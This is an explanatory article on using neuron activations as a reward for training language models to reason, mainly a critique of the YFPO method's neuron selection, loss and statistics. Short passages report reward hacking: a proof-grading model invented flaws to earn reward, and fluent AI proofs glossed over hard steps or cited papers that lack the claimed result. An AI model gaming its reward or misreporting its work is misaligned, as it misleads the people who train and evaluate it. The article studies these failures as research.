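# Neuron activations as a training signal for reasoning

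## Neurons, activations and the training signals built from them

Rewarding neuron activations is a proposed way of training language models to reason better. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually improve its reasoning by rewarding what it writes, such as a correct final answer or a response that human judges prefer. The proposal adds a reward for what happens inside the network as it writes. For instance, *YFPO* (Le, 2026) rewards higher values in a set of internal coordinates linked to mathematics. The assumption is that these values rise when the model uses its mathematical machinery, and that using it more will help the model solve more problems.

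### Inside a feed-forward layer

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that carry one vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. Attention layers update each token's vector using information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

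Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer, without its constant terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

where *x* is the incoming vector, *K* and *V* are tables of numbers that the model learns in training, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The layer multiplies *x* by every key, applies *f*, and so obtains one number per key. A neuron is one of these numbered positions, and its activation is the number it takes at one token of one text. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

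An example with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Let the incoming vector be (1, 2), the keys (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), and the values (0.5, −1) and (3, 3). The vector's dot products with the keys are 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into activations of 2 and 0. The second neuron therefore contributes nothing, and the output is 2 × (0.5, −1) = (1, −2). If the incoming vector at another token is (−1, 4), both activations are 1 and the output is (0.5, −1) + (3, 3) = (3.5, 2).

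Most recent models use a gated version of this layer, which comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted the SwiGLU variant, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Its parts are usually called the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). The gate and up projections each turn *x* into one number per neuron. The layer applies Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, to the gate number and multiplies the result by the up number. The product is the neuron's activation. The down projection, which takes the place of *V*, turns the activations into the output.

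Because of gating, activations can fall well below zero. If a neuron's gate number is 2, Swish gives about 1.76, and with an up number of −0.5 the activation is −0.88. The layer then subtracts 0.88 times the neuron's value from the residual stream. This changes the output as much as an activation of +0.88 would, but a reward for higher average activation would count the neuron as less active than one at zero.

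Some papers also use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the layer's output, as Le does when reading activations after the down projection. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. In the two-neuron layer, the first output coordinate rose from 1 to 3.5 between the two tokens while the first neuron's activation fell from 2 to 1. A finding about output coordinates therefore cannot be assumed to hold for neurons, or the reverse.

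To find out what neurons respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that gave the highest activations and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the texts often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a subject, such as television shows. The method examines only each neuron's highest activations, uses one annotator per neuron, and shows more about which texts activate a neuron than about how the neuron affects the answer. A single neuron also has little effect on the prediction by itself. A typical text gave non-zero activations in 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed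 from that of every individual neuron in it.

This is why rewards built on activations use sets of neurons. A response of a few hundred tokens produces millions of activations across a model's layers, and a designer has to choose some neurons and reduce their values to one number per response, usually by averaging.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use "feature" to mean a direction or pattern in the activations that represents a concept, often one spread over many neurons. In the toy layer, a feature could be the first activation minus the second, which is 2 at the first token and 0 at the other, although neither neuron alone would reveal it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the motivating intuition that a model learning to predict text well should come to represent the hidden factors that shaped the text, such as whether a claim is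 true.

Researchers commonly read a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. To build one for correctness, they have the model solve many problems, mark each solution right or wrong, and fit a set of weights that turns the recorded activations into a probability of "right". If the probe works on new problems, the activations contain information about correctness. But Prasad and colleagues caution that, unless changing the representation also changes the model's behaviour, there is no good reason to think the model uses it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on models answering multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. The probes could identify reasoning bent to fit the hint even where the written reasoning did not easily reveal it.

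Sparse autoencoders find features without the labels a probe needs, so no one has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to rebuild a model's activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features this way from two small models working on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and copied a few of them from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the correct answer more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. Training a sparse autoencoder may not always be worth the extra work, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly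 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a model's own neurons are almost as easy to interpret.

### Rewards for what the model writes

Any reward computed from a model's internals has to compete with or add to rewards computed only from its output. One family of output-based rewards starts from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. These methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward and the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

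Developers used to train a separate model to estimate these rewards and then train the language model to score highly on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate model. Suppose the aim is high reward without straying far from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. The best possible policy then has a known form, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the policy: β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the response, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for one pair:

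$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The preferred response is *y_w* and the rejected one is *y_l*; π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model; σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, then with β = 0.1 the bracketed term is 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates, but the formula includes nothing about why a response is better.

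When a program can check the answer, developers don't need preferences. The company DeepSeek introduced the most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of solutions to one question (DeepSeek used 64), and each solution gets a reward. In the simplest version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solutions get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every token of a correct solution more likely and every token of a wrong one less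 likely, while limiting how much the model can change.

An outcome reward is based on the final answer. DeepSeek also tried process rewards, where a trained model scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token, so a good step in a failed solution can still earn credit.

### Why look inside

Outcome rewards are sparse. A solution may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single reward at the end. If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Process rewards give feedback on intermediate steps, but Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* that the step-by-step labels are costly. Running the model already produces activations at every token.

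Outcome rewards also give all correct solutions the same score. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel, and a 0/1 reward reinforces the flawed route as strongly as a sound one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the checker may also reject a correct solution because the model formatted its answer differently.

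Many tasks have no cheap checker. A proof has no final number to compare with a reference answer. Factual claims in a long answer have to be looked up one by one, by a person or a stronger model with a search engine. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probe-based reward costs about a ninetieth as much as such a grader. A checker can still be built for some of these tasks. Shao and colleagues used experts' scores to train a language model to grade proofs. They then had to train another model to check that the flaws it reported were real, because the grader could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws.

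Han and colleagues offer a more principled argument for using internal measurements. They prove that two different attention patterns can produce exactly the same result, so a reward based on text would be the same for both. The proof supports their case less than it seems to, because if the two patterns give the same result, everything later in the network is also the same, and it is hard to see why one deserves more reward. The proof does show that internal measurements can differ when nothing that matters to the answer differs.

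### Topic, engagement and correctness

An activation that runs high on good mathematical solutions might be tracking the topic, the model's engagement (its actual use of a domain's machinery to produce its output), or correctness. These are easy to confuse because they occur together in a typical worked solution, but it is easy to find examples where they don't. An essay on Newton's quarrel with Leibniz is on topic but needs hardly any calculation. A baker's question about stretching a recipe from four people to ten needs arithmetic but may contain no mathematical vocabulary. A model that has memorised the answer to a well-known puzzle can be right without working anything out.

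There is evidence that trained models can answer correctly without relying on their written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each successive token and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They compared the results before and after training with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, mostly using a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy generally improved, but the answer came to depend less on the reasoning on 19 of the tasks, and the dependence ended up near zero on 18. It reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

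These results concern only the text. A model whose written steps don't contribute to its answer may still be doing useful computation in its layers, which is a reason to look inside it. Researchers also disagree about how far the findings extend to the strongest systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that written reasoning need not reflect what goes on in the model, while OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck dismisses some earlier critical results as artefacts of obsolete models.

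The hardest case for an internal reward is a proof that is fluent and wrong. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. In the project's next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but the referees repeatedly found solutions that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that does not contain the claimed result.

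If a set of mathematics neurons tracks the topic, its activations will be high from the first line of such a proof to the last. If it tracks engagement, they may also be high, since the routine algebra is real algebra and the model presumably did it. Suppose the proof is 2,000 tokens long and the gap is in one 20-token sentence. Even if every activation in the set dropped to zero during that sentence, the average over an otherwise uniform proof would fall by 1%, and more routine work could easily make up the difference. Only a signal that tracks correctness would give the proof a lower score because of the gap, and averaging may hide even that drop.

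So we can conclude very little from a high activation on good solutions until someone has shown whether it tracks topic, engagement or correctness. Using the activation in training adds another problem, because it becomes a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of what they want. A proxy can stop tracking the target once a model learns to increase it. For every signal of this kind, we therefore need to know which of the three it tracks and whether it still does so once it is rewarded.

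## A proposal to reward neurons linked to mathematics

Yifan Le's YFPO (Yoked Feature Preference Optimization), published in May 2026, is a complete example of a reward built on neuron activations. Le first looks for neurons that contribute to a model's output on mathematical text. YFPO then supplements ordinary preference training with a reward for making these neurons more active on preferred solutions than on rejected ones.

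### Choosing the neurons

Le chose the neurons by relevance, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a given output. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in a version for transformers that Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in *AttnLRP* (2024). The method starts from a single output number, such as the model's score for the next token, and works backward through the network. At each layer it divides the number among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to what each one added. Where a layer computes weighted sums, the rule is

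$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here *a_i* is the activation of neuron *i*, *w_ji* is the weight connecting it to unit *j* in the next layer, *z_j* is the total input to unit *j*, and *R_j* is the relevance already assigned to that unit. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose three neurons have activations of −2, 4 and 1, and their weights to one output are −1.5, 0.5 and −1. They contribute 3, 2 and −1, so the output is 4. If the relevance to be divided is also 4, the rule gives the neurons relevances of 3, 2 and −1, which again add up to 4. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this conservation principle, under which the neurons' contributions in every layer sum to the model's score for its prediction.

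Transformers also multiply computed numbers together, for instance in attention and in gated feed-forward layers, and it is less obvious how to divide relevance between the factors. AttnLRP gives each of two factors half of their product's relevance. But *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. It also confirms the violation in experiments on linear attention layers. For example, in the product *abc*, *a* gets a quarter of the relevance if the network multiplies *a* by *b* first, but half if it multiplies *b* by *c* first. A ranking of neurons by relevance therefore depends partly on how the network's designers arranged the arithmetic.

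There is better evidence that AttnLRP identifies relevant words than that it identifies relevant neurons. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how the model's confidence fell. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. A good attribution method should produce a large gap between the two confidence curves. For next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7B, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 9.79 for the best rival method and about zero for a random order.

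For neurons, Achtibat and colleagues offered demonstrations instead. Given a prompt about where ice bears live, the small model Phi-1.5 answered "Arctic", and AttnLRP traced the answer partly to a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This is good evidence that the two neurons can change the output, but weaker evidence about how much either contributes in normal use, because the researchers changed both at once and amplified one strongly.

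Le ranked the model's neurons by relevance on mathematical text, kept the top 1,024, and left this set unchanged throughout training. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, has half a billion parameters. Each of its 24 layers has 4,864 neurons and 896 output coordinates, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A set of 1,024 would be 0.9% of all the neurons, or 4.8% of all the output coordinates. The difference between these percentages matters because the two versions of YFPO read different quantities.

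### The margin and the loss

Le's training data are preference pairs of mathematical solutions. The method computes a neuron score *s(y)* for each response *y* by averaging the activations of the chosen set. The neuron reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{YFPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\bigl[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr]$$

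where λ sets the strength of the bonus. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.45, the margin is 0.05, and with λ = 0.1 the bonus lowers a DPO loss of 0.69 by 0.005. With λ = 0 the method is plain DPO.

Taking a difference is sensible. Both responses address the same mathematical problem, so much of the activation caused by the topic should cancel. But the remaining difference need not reflect correctness, because the preferred solution may contain more algebra or less explanation in words, and either could shift the average.

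The DPO part of the loss flattens once the model ranks a pair correctly. Its slope with respect to its bracketed term is 0.50 at the start and falls to 0.05 when that term reaches 3. The slope with respect to the neuron margin, however, is λ no matter how large the margin is. The reference model also appears only in the DPO part, so the neuron bonus has no term that keeps the activations near their original values. This makes it easier for the margin to grow without any improvement in reasoning.

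Le reads the activations from the model in training, and the gradient passes through them. There is little alternative with this kind of data, because the responses are fixed texts. A frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, would give each pair the same margin throughout training, and a constant has no gradient. The bonus therefore teaches the model to process existing solutions differently, with higher activations on the good ones, rather than to write solutions that activate its mathematics neurons. Any gain in accuracy has to come indirectly, through the weights that produce both those activations and the model's own answers.

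The first version of YFPO explains why this should help by comparing the activity of the selected neurons to "reflexive behavioral signals" and treating it as a coarse indication that the model is using a capability. Le also says there that the method does not assume these neurons characterize mathematical ability. That caveat is fair, whether or not the comparison with reflexes holds. The method could work even if the model does mathematics elsewhere, provided that pushing these neurons' activations apart improves its answers, which only a training experiment can establish.

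### Two versions of the score

Le changed the score between versions. The first version uses the absolute values of the neurons' activations. The later version uses the signed values of the layers' outputs after the down projection, then subtracts the training batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Each change affects how the model can earn the bonus. With absolute values, −2 counts as much as +2, so the score measures how far the chosen neurons are from zero. With signed values, moving from −2 to zero counts as an increase. Standardizing puts the numbers on a common scale and removes one easy way to raise the margin. Doubling every activation would double an unstandardized margin but leave a standardized one unchanged.

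The signed score also has a drawback, because a network's output coordinates have no natural positive direction. One could reverse the sign of a coordinate everywhere in Qwen2, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. The signed bonus would then push that coordinate the opposite way. A reward that depends on this arbitrary choice is hard to interpret as rewarding the use of a capability, unless the designer first works out which direction helps on mathematical problems. Using absolute values avoids this difficulty.

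The two versions give the same accuracies although their scores differ, so readers cannot tell from the published numbers which reward works better.

### When a helpful neuron earns less

Rewarding the activation of neurons selected for their relevance can reduce the contributions they were selected for. The first of the three neurons in the earlier example has an activation of −2 and a weight of −1.5, so it contributes +3 to an output of 4. This is more than either of the others contributes, so a ranking by relevance would put it first. If training raises its activation to zero, a signed score goes up, but the neuron's contribution disappears and the output falls from 4 to 1. If that output were the model's score for the correct next token, the reward would have made the correct token less likely.

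Using absolute values prevents this mistake, since the score would fall from 2 to 0, but it allows another. At a different token, the same neuron may have an activation of +2 and a contribution of −3. The absolute value is 2 in both cases, so the reward is the same whether the neuron's contribution is helpful or harmful.

Both mistakes occur because rewarding the activation alone ignores the gradient, which measures how the output responds to the neuron, including whether a higher activation raises or lowers it. Relevance includes both factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it for forecasting models by multiplying the activation by a modified gradient. A designer could reward relevance instead, but computing it already takes a backward pass through the network, and training on it would mean differentiating through that pass as well. Giving each neuron a fixed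 sign according to its usual effect on correct answers would take less computation, but it would still fail for neurons whose effect changes with the context.

The arithmetic proves that the mismatch is possible, and gated layers do produce negative activations, but this doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs among Le's 1,024 neurons. That would be straightforward to measure by comparing the sign of each selected neuron's activation with the sign of its relevance across a few thousand solutions.

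Four months before YFPO, Le and Li (2026) warned in *CRANE* that "activation does not imply functional necessity." YFPO takes its selection procedure from this work. Le and Li wanted to find the neurons that LLaMA 2-7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. For each language, they computed every neuron's relevance on many texts and selected neurons whose relevance distribution was unusually peaked or heavy-tailed. They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen by LAPE, an activation-based method, and with an equal number of random neurons.

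Zeroing the neurons that LAPE linked to English by their activation lowered accuracy on MMLU, an English test, from 45.79% to 45.76%. Zeroing random neurons lowered it to 42.49%, and zeroing those chosen by relevance lowered it to 34.83%. The neurons chosen by activation therefore mattered less to the model than random ones. The experiment concerned languages and a different model, and switching neurons off is not the same as rewarding them. Still, the result casts some doubt on YFPO, which selects neurons by relevance but bases its reward on their activation.

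### Results on school mathematics

Le trained on Math-Step-DPO-10K, a public set of mathematical preference pairs, with the usual DPO setting of β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In each run, Le trained for three passes through the data and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights) after each pass. Le tested the checkpoints on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Since the number of problems is known, one can convert the accuracies into numbers of problems solved.

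| Model | Best checkpoint | Problems solved | Average of three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.54% | 482 | – |
| DPO | 36.62% | 483 | 36.49% |
| YFPO | 37.38% | 493 | 37.00% |

The starting accuracy agrees with the 36.5% that Yang and colleagues report for this model, which suggests that Le's test was set up properly. DPO had almost no effect on accuracy. Its best checkpoint solved one more problem than the starting model, and its three checkpoints averaged slightly fewer than the starting model. That average and best score imply that each DPO checkpoint solved between 478 and 483 problems. YFPO is therefore being compared with a weak baseline, and its own best checkpoint solved only 11 more problems than the starting model.

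In a second experiment, Le used a random subset of about 2,000 pairs and tried several values of λ. YFPO's best checkpoint again beat DPO's under more than one setting, but the result depended on the strength of the reward and the stage of training. Le notes visible variation between checkpoints and therefore reports both best and average scores.

In the training curves from this smaller experiment, DPO's margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the better response, followed much the same course with and without the bonus. The course of the neuron reward differed with the value of λ. Le concludes that the bonus acts on training without wrecking the preference learning, and the curves support that. They are poor evidence that the neurons matter for reasoning, because adding any quantity to a loss will normally change that quantity during training.

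All of this concerns one small model from 2024. The largest model in the same family, Qwen2-72B, already solved 89.5% of GSM8K before any preference training. An intervention that helps a model solving a third of school problems might do nothing for one that solves nearly all of them. It might also work better in the larger model, if that model's internal mechanisms for mathematics are better developed.

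### What a gain of ten problems can show

YFPO's advantage over DPO is 0.76 percentage points, or ten problems. To judge whether it could be chance, one can treat the test problems as a sample from all the problems of that kind, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* problems is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{1319}} \approx 0.013$$

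or about 1.3 points for each score. A 95% confidence interval around YFPO's best result runs from roughly 34.8% to 40.0%, which easily includes the scores of DPO and the untrained model. This is a common situation. A gap of 2 points on a test with a few thousand items is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), whose reanalysis of a public leaderboard found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

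But that calculation is too strict a test of YFPO, because both models answered the same problems. The uncertainty about the difference between them therefore comes only from problems that one model solves and the other misses. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard test for such paired results, McNemar's test. It squares the difference between the numbers of problems that each model alone solved, then divides by the total of those two numbers. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

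Suppose the two models differ on 10% of the problems, or 132. A net gain of ten would mean that YFPO solved 71 problems that DPO missed and missed 61 that DPO solved. McNemar's statistic would be 100 / 132 = 0.76, far below the threshold. If the models differed on only 26 problems, with 18 gains and 8 losses, the statistic would be 3.85, just above the threshold. Two models trained from the same starting point at a low learning rate might agree that closely, so the 10% assumption would need to be checked against their answers.

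Under that assumption, how large a test would someone need to confirm a true gain of this size? For paired scores, Miller's formula for the number of problems reduces to approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.10}{0.0076^2} \approx 13{,}600$$

where *d* is the share of problems whose outcome changes and δ is the gain. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The answer is about ten times the size of GSM8K's test set. A repeat of the experiment on GSM8K itself would have only about a 14% chance of producing a significant result.

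Card and colleagues warn that significant findings from underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the true effect. In this example, with 132 changed outcomes, a net gain would have to reach about 23 problems, or 1.7 points, to be significant. That is more than twice the true gain, so every significant gain would overstate the method's effect.

Greedy decoding gives one answer per problem, and a tiny change in the model's probabilities can turn it from right to wrong. Sampling many answers to each problem and averaging their scores gives a finer measure, so a clearer result may not require 13,600 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the models' answers typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging it away lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

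With 64 sampled answers per problem from each model, GSM8K would be large enough to detect a gain of 0.76 points, since Miller's formula gives a requirement of about 1,050 problems. This assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems, as in one of Miller's examples, and that the two models' true success rates on a given problem typically differ by about 5 points in either direction. Accuracy under sampling can differ from accuracy under greedy decoding, but measuring it would be a much better way to tell the two models apart.

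### Picking the best checkpoint

YFPO's 37.38% is the best of several scores on the test problems, but the calculations so far treat it as the score of a model chosen in advance. Picking the highest score favours lucky results, and this effect grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose, for example, that the neuron bonus does nothing, and all checkpoints vary around the same true accuracy with a standard deviation of five problems. On average, the best of three independent DPO checkpoints would score about four problems above that accuracy. If a researcher tried four values of λ for YFPO, with three checkpoints each, the best of the twelve would score about eight above it. YFPO would then appear to beat DPO by about four problems.

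The assumptions in this example may overstate the role of chance. DPO's checkpoints scored within five problems of one another, so their standard deviation was smaller than five, and checkpoints from a single run are more alike than independent results. However, YFPO's scores varied enough for Le to comment on it. Averaging over three checkpoints avoids part of the problem and still favours YFPO by 0.51 points, or about seven problems, but it doesn't correct for choosing the most successful λ. It would be cleaner to choose both the checkpoint and λ on a separate set of problems and run the final test once.

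### Missing seeds and missing controls

Le describes the experiments as small in scale, with two important gaps: they include no runs with several random seeds and no random-neuron baseline.

A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Le used seed 42 throughout. Using one seed for both methods makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how much the scores would have changed if only the seed had been different. Even a perfectly precise test of the saved models couldn't show this, because it would compare two particular sets of weights, not two training methods.

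*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that would be easy to adapt. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. For YFPO, the equivalent would be several DPO runs that differ only in their seeds. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, detecting a true advantage of 0.76 points with 80% power would take about ten runs of each method, which is practical with a model this small.

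The random-neuron control would repeat YFPO with 1,024 randomly chosen neurons, to separate the effect of the choice of neurons from the effect of having any bonus at all. Any added term changes the gradients and so the path of training. Training the network to separate preferred from rejected responses internally might help a little whichever neurons are used, or might simply produce more varied checkpoints to choose from. If random neurons produced the same ten-problem gain, there would be no reason to credit it to the mathematics neurons. As Le points out, the 2,000-pair experiment can't replace this control because it used randomly selected training examples, not neurons.

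Le and Li's own results show why this control is worth running. Zeroing the neurons they selected for Vietnamese reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.22% to 22.33%, while zeroing random neurons reduced it only to 36.00%. The selected neurons clearly mattered for Vietnamese, although zeroing them also lowered accuracy on the English and Chinese tests by several points. Zeroing the neurons selected for Chinese lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.70% to 33.14%, but zeroing random ones lowered it further, to 31.65%. Le and Li claim that their method caused more language-specific damage than both baselines in every setting, but their table gives the Chinese neurons a score of 0.08 on that measure and the random ones 0.15. Without the random comparison, the 1.6-point drop on the Chinese test would have looked like evidence that the selection had worked for Chinese too.

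## Analogies with reflexes and brain recordings

Le's comparison between neuron activations and reflexes has precedents in psychology and brain science, where researchers often infer a mental process from a signal that people don't deliberately produce. Some of these inferences are sound, but others have misled people for decades. Researchers have also rewarded animals for the activity of single brain cells, which is closer to what YFPO does to a model.

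### Pupil width and mental effort

People's pupils widen when they think hard. In the 1960s, Eckhard Hess and James Polt measured people's pupils during mental arithmetic. The pupils began to widen at the start of a problem, were widest just before the answer and then returned to normal. Harder problems made them widen more. In 1966, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty asked people to remember strings of three to seven digits. Their pupils widened as they took in the digits and narrowed as they recited them. *Pupillometry*, a review of about fifty years of this research, describes the response as an estimate of the "intensity" of mental activity, which researchers can measure continuously whether or not the person is aware of it.

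Le wants to use a model's neurons in a similar way, as a running measure of how much the model is drawing on its mathematical machinery. But effort is different from success. Harder problems widen people's pupils more, and people also get them wrong more often. In a mixed set of problems, the widest pupils may therefore go with the most mistakes, and grading students by pupil width would reward them for struggling.

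The pupil also reacts to emotion, arousing stimuli and changes in light, as *Pupil Dilation Reflects the Creation and Retrieval of Memories* recounts, so the teacher's students could raise their marks by dimming the lights. Psychologists can still use the measure because they keep the lighting constant and compare people on tasks of known difficulty. YFPO has a similar safeguard, since it pairs solutions to the same problem, but a clumsy solution may need more calculation than an elegant one, and a solution that takes a wrong turn may need even more.

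### From an active brain region to a mental process

Brain scans are a closer parallel, because they measure activity in the organ that does the thinking. In a typical study, researchers choose a task that requires some mental process and see which brain regions become more active. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that researchers often reason in the opposite direction. They see activity in a region that other studies found active during a certain process, and conclude that the process took place. In one of his examples, researchers found that the striatum, a region associated with reward, was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

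Poldrack calls this reverse inference. It is invalid as a piece of deductive logic unless the region is active only when the process takes place. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

Here *C* means that the process is engaged and *A* that the region is active. *P(C)* is the prior, the probability of *C* before seeing the scan. The result depends heavily on *P(A | not C)*, how often the region is active when the process is absent. If a region is active during almost every process, its activity is very weak evidence for any one of them.

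Poldrack applied the rule to the common assumption that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is using language. He searched BrainMap, a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide at that location. The cube was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19%, and in 199 of the other 2,353, or 8.5%. Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives the new odds. If language was as likely as not beforehand, the new odds are 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

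Le's reasoning has the same form. Certain neurons contribute strongly to the model's output on mathematical text, so their activity on a new solution suggests that the model is using a mathematical capability. Calculating a Bayes factor for this inference would require knowing how active the same neurons are when the model is doing something else.

The prior is another problem for YFPO. Reverse inference is most informative when one doesn't already know whether the process is taking place. Le's training data consist entirely of mathematical solutions, so the model is probably doing some mathematics on nearly all of them. If the prior is 0.95, a Bayes factor of 2.3 raises it only to about 0.98, for rejected and preferred solutions alike. To distinguish the two, the activations would have to show how much mathematical work the model is doing, or how well it is doing it. Poldrack's figures for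 Broca's area don't help with this, because they record only whether the region was active.

Poldrack's own paper contains much of a good reply to his criticism. If a region responds to one process and few others, its activity is strong evidence for that process. Smaller regions tended to be more selective in his data, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. He also suggested that sets of regions working together might be more selective than single regions, and that behavioural evidence, such as response times, could raise the prior. Later, he and other researchers used machine learning on much larger collections of scans to work out which patterns of activity predict a mental process.

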